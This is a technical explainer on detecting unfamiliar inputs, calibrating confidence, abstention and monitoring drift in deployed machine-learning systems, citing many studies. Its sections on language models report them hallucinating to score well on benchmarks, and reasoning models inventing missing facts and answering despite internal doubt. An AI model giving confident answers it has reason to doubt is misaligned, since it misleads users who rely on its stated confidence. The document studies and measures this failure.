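p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

A likelihood model estimates only the denominator. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example with one measurement. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a curve of the same width centred on 2. The correct model of the familiar inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, flags only high values and reaches 0.92. The wrong model does better because its centre happens to be shifted away from the unfamiliar inputs, and nobody could arrange that without knowing where those inputs are.

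*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, by Zhang and Wischik, therefore defends the ratio as the principled score. But to use it, developers need a stand-in for the numerator. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) lists stand-ins from earlier work, including a model of image backgrounds and a model of images in general. With each one, developers assume something about what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

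Detectors built on classifiers have a different mismatch, between uncertainty and unfamiliarity. In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) write that "uncertain is not unknown" and that unknown inputs don't have to look uncertain to the system, because its confidence only compares the known labels with each other.

Li and colleagues measured how often a classifier's confidence fails to reflect whether an image is familiar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier has low confidence. Confidence-based scores separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores were also close to chance at detecting unfamiliar photographs of striped textures, which the classifiers labelled as confidently as familiar images. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar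 images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

Distance-based scores instead measure how far an input's features are from those seen in training. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. In tests with ImageNet models, choosing the most informative features raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best features for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

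Li and colleagues argue that the usual remedies leave the mismatch in place:

- Bayesian methods and ensembles, which compare several plausible models, measure uncertainty about which model is right. More familiar data reduce this uncertainty, but novel objects remain just as novel. In a test with three categories, detection got worse as the training set grew.
- Adding an "anything else" category works for things that resemble its training examples. One network learned to tell keyboards and porcupines from cups and skyscrapers. It then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but could not do so accurately for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
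- Outlier exposure improved detection in most of their tests, but it cost more than 10% in accuracy on altered images of known objects, because it trains the network to be unsure about a wide range of inputs.

Developers usually want a classifier to ignore changes in lighting or position, but the last result suggests that the better it does so, the less useful its outputs are for detecting those changes.

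Their central premise is that training doesn't require a classifier to learn what separates familiar things from everything else. The premise is strongest for a network with two or three categories. They accept that training on many categories helps, but the largest model they tested, pretrained on web-scale data, still had what they call irreducible error of more than 5%. Like Garrepalli, they estimated this figure with an oracle detector, using a simple linear one on the final features. A more flexible detector, or one that also uses earlier layers, might do better, so the figure isn't a proven limit. Some of their evidence is also unfair to detectors. For example, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted as familiar over 95% of examples from a second collection. That collection poses the same kind of problem with the same three labels, so accepting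 them may have been correct.

Whether acceptance was right depends on the answer, which is why some researchers score detectors by the errors they catch. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe FD-Shifts, a benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues from 2023, which treats unfamiliar inputs as one cause of failure alongside ordinary mistakes. Suppose a classifier handles 100 images, with these results:

| Images | Number | Classifier's answer |
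|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80 | Right |
| Familiar | 10 | Wrong |
| Known objects in strange light | 5 | Right |
| Novel objects | 5 | Wrong |

A perfect novelty detector rejects the ten images in the last two rows, leaving ten errors among 90 answers. A perfect error detector that also rejects ten images leaves five errors. FD-Shifts ranks scores by the errors that remain as the system rejects more inputs, and simple confidence scores often did about as well as specialised methods. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's tests, simple confidence scores were the best at catching mistakes on familiar images, but other kinds of score often did better on unfamiliar ones. A system that receives both kinds of image may therefore need two scores.

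### Guarantees and what they assume

Some methods give a mathematical guarantee for any anomaly score, good or bad. One uses conformal p-values. The developers compute the scores of n normal inputs that they kept out of training. For a new input with score A, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of the n scores that are at least A) / (n + 1)

If 12 of 999 normal images score at least as high as the new one, p is 13/1,000, or 0.013. If the system flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less, it will flag at most 5% of normal inputs on average.

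The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that if the new input is normal, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. This fails if the normal inputs change. When a hospital switches to portable X-ray machines, healthy lungs may start to produce high scores, and the false-alarm rate can rise far above 5%. The guarantee also doesn't cover the detection rate. Random scores would satisfy the guarantee but catch only about 5% of anomalies.

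The 2018 method from the Oregon State grant, by Liu and colleagues, does address the detection rate. It needs a clean sample of known things and an unlabelled sample from actual use, in which a share α is novel. Let F₀ be the share of known things that score below a threshold, Fₐ the share of novel things that do, and Fₘ the share in the unlabelled sample. Since the unlabelled sample is a mixture,

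Fₘ = (1 − α)F₀ + αFₐ, so Fₐ = [Fₘ − (1 − α)F₀] / α

The developers can therefore estimate how many novel objects the detector misses without identifying any of them. Suppose 80% of known insects and 74% of the unlabelled images score below the threshold, and 10% of the unlabelled images are novel. Then Fₐ is (0.74 − 0.9 × 0.8)/0.1 = 0.2, so the detector misses 20% of the novel objects. The developers can lower the threshold until the estimate reaches a target such as 5%.

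An upper bound on α is enough in practice. If the developers assume 20% when the truth is 10%, they estimate that the detector misses half of the novel objects, and they lower the threshold further than necessary. This causes more false alarms but keeps the detection rate up. If they assume 7%, the estimated miss rate falls slightly below zero, and they conclude that the detector misses nothing, even though it misses a fifth of the novel objects. The method also assumes that known objects look the same in both samples and that later novel objects resemble those in the unlabelled sample.

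The estimate is unstable when anomalies are rare, because the formula divides by α. In the example, an error of one percentage point in Fₘ changes Fₐ by ten points. If only one input in 1,000 is novel, estimating Fₐ to within five points would take roughly 100 million unlabelled images.

### False alarms when anomalies are rare

Rarity also lowers the share of alarms that are real, as with the novel moths from Panama. Let π be the share of inputs that are anomalous, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The probability that an alarm is real is

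πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

Suppose one input in 1,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 95% of anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 100,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 anomalies but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs, so only 1.9% of its alarms are real. Most of the detectors described earlier are worse than this one. The improved CLIP detector missed 31% of outside images at the same false-alarm rate, so it would catch 69 of the anomalies and raise the same 4,995 false alarms.

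If one input in ten were unfamiliar, 68% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. On a test set with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, 95% would be correct, so a benchmark can make alarms look far more reliable than they will be in use.

If one input in 1,000 is an anomaly, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, with no loss of detection, for half of the alarms to be real. With n held-out normal images, a conformal p-value can't go below 1/(n + 1), so reaching that rate takes more than 1,000 such images, however good the score is.

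A detector can be useful even when few of its alarms are real. The one in the example reduces the number of anomalies that get through from 100 to five. Whether this justifies 4,995 false alarms depends on how disruptive each one is. Asking for a second photograph of an insect is a minor inconvenience, but braking hard on a motorway 4,995 times for no reason would itself be dangerous.

### What a safety case can claim

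Developers of systems that could injure people often have to present a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews what detectors can contribute to a safety case. The argument covers only the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which its developers intend it to work. Once the system leaves this domain, its safety guarantees no longer hold, so something has to detect the departure.

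The edge of the operational design domain isn't the edge of the training distribution, however. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three cases, using a traffic-sign reader built for Europe:

- A Chinese sign lies outside the design domain.
- A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples for the model to learn it.
- Another European sign is within what the training data cover, but the training settings left the model unable to recognise it.

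An anomaly score based on the training data may catch the rare European sign but miss a Chinese sign that resembles a European one. It is also unlikely to flag a sign that was common in training, so that case requires a method that recognises likely errors.

A safety case therefore can't rest on the claim that a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs in general. It can include a narrower claim that specifies the kinds of input, the detection and false-alarm rates, and the assumptions behind them, such as exchangeability or a maximum share of anomalies. If an assumption fails, the part of the argument that depends on it fails too. Hodge and colleagues say the case must also cover operation after deployment, including how to monitor whether the design assumptions still hold and how to respond to alerts.

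Developers need to test a monitor on about 300 independent examples of foreign road signs, with no misses, to claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them. The result applies only to signs like those they sampled. The safety case therefore also needs protection that works without an alarm, such as a limit on the vehicle's speed, for anything they didn't think to sample.

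## Recognising likely errors and declining to answer

To catch mistakes on familiar inputs, such as a common road sign, a system needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. If that probability is too low, the system can abstain and leave the case to a person or another program.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts N answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

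calibration error = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Discrimination, a separate property, is the tendency of right answers to get higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A states 70% confidence in every answer. Model B states 90% confidence in 50 answers, 45 of which are right, and 50% in the other 50, 25 of which are right. Model C gives the same answers as B but states 99% confidence where B states 90%, and 98% where B states 50%.

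| Model | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.285 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that any classifier can be perfectly calibrated if it predicts the overall frequency of each label for every input. They therefore also report the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and a model needs both good calibration and confidence that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones to get a low score.

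### Noise and ignorance

A model's confidence can be low because the input is noisy or ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has not learned enough (epistemic uncertainty). More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty.

A blurred photograph of a stonefly may leave it unclear whether the insect is Calineuria or Doroneuria. This uncertainty is mostly noise, because a million more labelled photographs would not bring back the detail lost in the blur. The noise comes from the photograph rather than the insect, so a second, sharper photograph would remove it. If the training set contained no blurred photographs, some of the uncertainty would also come from ignorance of how the two genera look when blurred.

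A model may fail to identify a species in a sharp photograph because its training data didn't include that species. Labelled pictures of the new species will help, but more pictures of the known taxa won't help much.

One way to separate the two kinds is to train several models and compare their predictions. The entropy of their average prediction, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, splits exactly into two parts:

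total uncertainty = average entropy of each model's prediction + disagreement between models

The first part estimates noise and the second ignorance. With only two labels, the results might be:

| Photograph | Probability of Calineuria | Total | Noise | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred, known species | 50% from every model | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Unknown species, models differ | 95% from half, 5% from half | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
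| Unknown species, models agree | 95% from every model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The first two rows call for different responses, a new photograph in one case and a taxonomist in the other. The method fails in the third row, where the new species looks so much like Calineuria that every model labels it Calineuria. The estimates of noise and ignorance are both low, although none of the models was trained on that species. The distinction between noise and ignorance is sound, but a model's estimate of ignorance can be wrong for the same reason as its answer.

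### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if p is greater than t, so the system should answer when its confidence exceeds t and otherwise abstain. With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points. At a confidence of 0.7, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so abstaining is better. At 0.8, the expected score is +0.2.

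The rule needs both calibration and discrimination. With t = 0.75, model A never answers and scores 0. Model B answers only the 50 questions on which it states 90% confidence, and scores 45 − 5 × 3 = 30. Model C answers everything and scores 70 − 30 × 3 = −20.

Abstaining can also carry a penalty, for example because it uses up a specialist's time. If a correct answer scores 1, an error loses c and abstaining loses a, then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability p of being correct is greater than (c − a)/(1 + c). With c = 3, raising a from 0 to 0.5 lowers this threshold from 0.75 to 0.625, so a system with a confidence of 0.7 should now answer instead of abstaining.

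A risk-coverage curve shows the available trade-offs before anyone decides how to weigh wrong answers against unanswered questions. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The curve starts with the most confident answers and adds the rest in order of confidence. Model B has a risk of 10% at 50% coverage and 30% at full coverage. Model A's curve is flat at 30% because the model has no basis for choosing which questions to skip. Model C has the same curve as B because the curve depends only on the order of the confidences. Rescaling C's confidences would make it as useful as B, but no rescaling can help A choose which questions to skip.

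The curve also shows that B would have correctly answered 25 of the 50 questions it declines at t = 0.75.

### Ensembles and temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to rescale confidence. Developers divide a classifier's logits by a constant T before applying the softmax, and choose T using labelled examples kept out of training. With T = 3, logits of (8, 2, 1) give a top probability of 0.81 instead of 0.997, but the predicted label never changes. Developers can also build an ensemble by training several copies of a network from different random starting points and averaging their probabilities, which lowers confidence where the copies disagree.

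Ovadia and colleagues tested these methods on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. The table gives the median and 75th-percentile calibration error across these distortions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
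| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted photographs, but its calibration error grew considerably as the distortion increased, because the temperature T fits only the data used to choose it. Ensembles stayed better calibrated under distortion. A single network with twice as many filters did not match them, so their advantage doesn't come from size alone. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit but needed five times as much computation as a single network.

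Ensembles had limits too. On advertising data, their median calibration error was no better than that of an uncorrected network, and temperature scaling made it worse. In a test that mixed known and unknown bacteria, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

These networks were tiny by current standards, but language models have shown the same weakness when confidence corrected on one kind of data is used on another. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, recalibrated the confidence of small open models on one set of trivia questions and used it to decide which questions from another set they should answer. At a threshold of t = 0.75, this did worse than simply giving the models the option to abstain.

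### Semantic entropy

A language model's answer is a piece of text, and its probability depends on the wording as well as the content. "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability between them although they mean the same thing. A model that is sure of the answer can therefore look unsure. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, address this by measuring uncertainty over meanings:

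1. The model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A second language model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other, given the question.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster C_i, and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. The semantic entropy is −Σ_i P(C_i) log P(C_i). If it is high, the system can warn the user or decline to answer.

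If the model's probabilities aren't available, the share of the ten answers in each cluster can replace them. If all ten answers name Paris but each is worded differently, treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 2.30, while the semantic entropy is 0. The paper also describes a model that sometimes names one protein variant as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes another. If six answers named the first and four the second, the semantic entropy would be 0.67.

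Farquhar and colleagues tested the method with six models on five sets of questions, on subjects including trivia, biology and simple arithmetic. Its average AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. Asking the model whether its own answer was true, and using the probability it gave to "true", scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal features scored 0.687, and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

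The method also works on longer text. A program turned each of 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4 into questions and measured how much new answers to them varied. This detected false claims better overall than asking GPT-4 whether the claims were true.

Semantic entropy detects only errors that vary from one attempt to the next, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. A model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it in all ten answers, giving an entropy of zero, just as an ensemble can agree on the wrong name for an unknown species. The method also makes mistakes when it groups answers by meaning. In one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, which produced a false alarm. It also cannot distinguish an ambiguous question from a model's ignorance, since both can produce answers with several meanings. The models tested are now old,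 and Farquhar and colleagues noted that asking a model about its own answer seemed to work better with larger models, so semantic entropy's advantage over that approach may have narrowed.

### Why language models guess

When the researcher Adam Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday, "if you know", it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part explanation for such hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

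In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them, so the model has to have seen it. According to a result that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's error rate on facts like birthdays is at least about this share. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound applies to pretrained models that are calibrated, meaning they assign text about the right probability. A system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors.

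The second part is about why later training doesn't remove the habit. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so training a model to do well on them trains it to guess. This scoring is the abstention rule with t = 0, under which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining at any confidence above zero. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance.

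The argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how many hallucinations it causes. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 offer some support, since the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

Kalai and colleagues propose that mainstream tests should state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and penalise errors accordingly. (They give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) According to Moon, they later tried this on four frontier models. The models abstained more as t rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than if they had never answered.

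Smaller models did worse when Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 short questions. Adding a prompt line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate at t = 0.75 from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, and without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt stated the probability that their answer was correct, so poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't be the only problem. A high abstention rate may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt and have little to do with the threshold.

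*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that in a larger model, Gemma 27B, confidence predicted when the model would abstain but had too little effect on the decision. A rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold set by its instructions. Developers can avoid this problem by applying the threshold in separate software, provided the confidence is calibrated for the questions the system will receive.

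### Questions that have no answer

Some questions can't be answered however much a model knows. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. They collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These questions lack necessary information, rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, are matters of opinion or have no known answer. A model that asks for clarification or points out a false premise counts as abstaining. The benchmark's main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

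Abstention recall ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a medical set with missing details. Making models larger had almost no effect. Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which produce a long chain of working before they answer, with the models they were built from. The extra training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Letting one of the models reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention recall stayed the same or fell. When a question lacked necessary information, the models often invented it. Their working expressed more doubt than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal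 signs that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain.

These findings fit the argument about incentives. In another series of models, abstention fell after a training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, though Kirichenko and colleagues suggest only as a hypothesis that this training caused the fall. Instructions that described when to abstain raised recall without much unnecessary abstention, so the models had some ability to abstain appropriately that they didn't use by default. The model that judged the responses agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences are unreliable.

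All the models tested date from 2024 or early 2025. Reasoning training also doesn't always produce a model that guesses. In one edition of a factual benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, a reasoning version of Grok 4.20 was the most reliable at avoiding wrong answers when it lacked the right one. But that benchmark asks about obscure facts, and a model may be good at admitting that it lacks a fact and still fail to notice that a question leaves out a weight needed to answer it.

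### Current models and the cost of declining

The AA-Omniscience benchmark contains difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its instructions, as quoted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. Artificial Analysis (2025) scores a right answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and an abstention as 0, which corresponds to t = 0.5. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right.

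When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, only three frontier models scored above zero. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions, or about 49% of the total. In later editions, the best score rose to 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and then to 44 for GPT-6 Astra. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version with 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy.

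The published figures are enough to estimate how often these two models were right and wrong, and what they would have scored if errors had been penalised more heavily.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Score if an error costs 1 | If it costs 3 | If it costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 36% | 54 | 44 | 14 |

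Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher only if the penalty for an error is less than about half the reward for a right answer. The last two columns are exactly right only if neither model would change its answers when the instructions stated a higher penalty, which is unlikely.

The hallucination rate alone is a poor guide to usefulness, because a system that declines every question has a rate of zero. In an earlier edition of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that can probably answer few questions correctly.

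Declining to answer also passes work to someone else. Per 1,000 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon makes about 170 fewer errors than Claude Fable 5.1, but it gives 90 fewer right answers and leaves 260 more questions for people to deal with. If a right answer earns one point and an unanswered question loses none, Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher when the penalty for an error is more than about 0.5 points. If each unanswered question loses half a point for the time someone spends on it, the penalty for an error must be more than about 1.3 points.

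## Detecting change over time in deployed systems

A system that declines doubtful cases can still become less accurate, because its error rate also depends on the mix of cases it receives. Suppose a chest X-ray model is wrong on 2% of outpatients and 12% of inpatients, and its training data included plenty of both. If 20% of the patients are inpatients, the overall error rate is 4%. If that share grows to 60% over a year, the error rate doubles to 8%.

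Drift is a distribution shift that develops over time in a deployed system. The mix of images can change even when each image still resembles thousands in the training set, so a detector that scores images one at a time can miss it. Comparing batches can reveal the change. For example, if 20% of the patients in the training data were inpatients, a batch of 100 patients would typically include about 20 inpatients, give or take four, so a batch with 60 is a clear sign of change. However, comparing batches can miss a single unfamiliar image, since one photograph of a twig among 1,000 photographs of insects barely changes any average.

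### What a monitor can track

| Tracked quantity | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A new scanner or a different mix of patients | A change in the right answer for the same input |
| Outputs | A change in how often the model gives each answer | New errors that leave those frequencies the same |
| Confidence | More cases that the model is unsure about | Confident errors, such as a new disease that looks like a known one |
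| True labels | A rise in the error rate | Anything since the last labels arrived, and trouble in small groups |

Only labels can reveal a pure concept shift, in which P(y | x) changes and P(x) stays the same. The distribution of any quantity computed from the input alone, such as an anomaly score or a fixed model's answer and confidence, is unchanged by such a shift. An alarm based on that quantity therefore goes off exactly as often as it did before.

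*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained before there was a vaccine to predict deaths from COVID-19. Once most people had been vaccinated, it would dangerously overestimate the risk. If the model has no record of vaccination and the patients' images look the same as before, the mistake will show up only when its predictions are compared with patient outcomes.

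Labels can arrive late or stop arriving altogether. A prediction that a patient will die within two weeks takes up to two weeks to check. If an AI system reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, hospitals no longer have the disagreements between readers that they normally audit. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists should re-read a random selection of these X-rays.

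### Comparing old data with new

A two-sample test estimates how often two sets of data would differ this much by chance if both came from the same distribution. For a single number, such as the model's probability of pneumonia, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative shares:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

F(z) is the share of cases with a value of z or less. If 30% of old images and 45% of new ones have a probability of at most 0.2, the gap at that point is 0.15. At the usual 5% significance level, the gap has to exceed about 0.19 with 100 images in each set and about 0.06 with 1,000, so a gap of 0.15 would be significant only with the larger sets.

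Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare old and new sets of data with many dimensions, using a measure of similarity between pairs of cases. It adds the average similarity within the old set to the average within the new set, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. The result is close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests on datasets of small images altered by noise, rotations, missing categories and other changes. Tests on raw pixels did fairly badly. The best method overall ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the classifier's softmax outputs, with a stricter threshold to correct for running ten tests at once. The table shows how often this method detected the change.

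| Strength of shift | 20 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

A change that affected only a tenth of the images was also hard to detect. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that detectors for single inputs may work better in that case.

A statistically significant difference between old and new data does not always harm a model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues' tests found such a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but it was harmless. To judge whether a difference is harmful, they train a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, have someone label the images that it most confidently classifies as new, and check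 the original model's accuracy on those. This takes far fewer labels than checking every new image.

### Cumulative sums

A hospital that runs a two-sample test every day at the 5% level has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm within 60 days, if the days are independent. Stricter tests solve this but take longer to detect real changes. Sequential methods instead accumulate evidence from case to case.

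The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from 1954. Suppose a model's normal error rate is 5% and the hospital wants to know if it rises to 10%. Each time a true label arrives, the monitor multiplies a running total by the probability of that result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the normal rate:

- for an error, 0.10/0.05 = 2
- for a right answer, 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947

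If the total is below 1, the monitor resets it to 1 before the next case, so that a long good spell can't mask a later decline. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold c. (Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into the sum in the name.)

At the normal rate, 20 cases contain one error on average and multiply the total by about 2 × 0.947¹⁹ ≈ 0.72, so it tends to shrink. At the higher rate, ten cases contain one error on average and multiply the total by about 2 × 0.947⁹ ≈ 1.23, so it tends to grow. The table gives approximate averages, with times for a hospital that confirms 20 diagnoses a day.

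| Threshold c | Wait for a false alarm | Delay after the error rate rises to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 560 cases (4 weeks) | 80 cases (4 days) |
| 100 | 7,400 cases (1 year) | 190 cases (9 to 10 days) |
| 1,000 | 77,000 cases (over 10 years) | 300 cases (15 days) |

Each tenfold increase in the threshold adds about 110 cases to the delay and makes false alarms more than ten times rarer. Raising the threshold from 10 to 1,000 therefore allows about 11 more errors among the labelled cases before the alarm. If only one X-ray in ten gets a confirmed diagnosis, the number of extra errors across all X-rays is closer to 110. Labels that arrive two weeks late add two weeks to every delay in the table.

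The calculation also depends on having chosen the right rates. If errors rise only to 7%, the total still tends to shrink (over 100 cases, 2⁷ × 0.947⁹³ ≈ 0.84), and the alarm may take a very long time to go off. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) criticises CUSUM for needing strong assumptions about the data before and after the change, although people usually don't know what the change will look like.

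### Betting against stability

Conformal test martingales avoid those assumptions. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes them in terms of a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the data are changing. Each new case gets a conformal p-value that ranks it among all the cases so far. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One possible bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p, which gives 1.4 for a p-value of 0.1 and 0.6 for one of 0.9. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would take the capital past 100. If nothing has changed, the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

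During a long period without change, the gambler loses nearly all the capital and may take a long time to win it back once a change occurs. Vovk and colleagues therefore apply CUSUM to the capital, so that the alarm depends on how far the capital has risen from its lowest point.

One test used models that had learned to predict quality ratings for white wines and then received red ones. With the best combination of model and score, the median delay before an alarm was 55 wines. With the worst, it was about 720, and at least a quarter of runs produced no alarm in 1,000 red wines. A score based only on how far each wine's measurements lay from the training data needed 29, but it ignores the labels and would react as quickly to a harmless change.

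Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, object that these martingales measure change rather than harm. In their simulations, slow drifts produced similar paths whether they were harmless or harmful, and only sharp changes set off the alarm consistently. The capital can also start to fall after a change, because later cases are ranked partly against each other and the new conditions become normal. The martingales also did badly when the shift came at the start or after only 100 cases, but this seems less damaging because Vovk and colleagues first run theirs on about 1,100 cases held back from training.

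### Tracking the error rate directly

Podkopaev and Ramdas's own method tests whether the model's risk, its average loss, has risen by more than a tolerance ε. From held-out cases, the developers compute an upper bound U on the risk under the original conditions. As labels arrive, the monitor updates a lower bound L_t on the risk in use, and raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε

L_t comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds over time that all hold together with a stated probability. The chance of ever raising a false alarm therefore stays below a chosen limit, however often someone checks. The guarantee holds even if the data keep drifting, but it requires a bounded loss and at least some true labels.

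One test of a monitor used a network trained on clean handwritten digits. Of the distortions tested, only moving the digit within the frame consistently raised the network's error rate beyond the tolerance, though to a person it looks like the mildest. The monitor correctly raised no alarm for the others.

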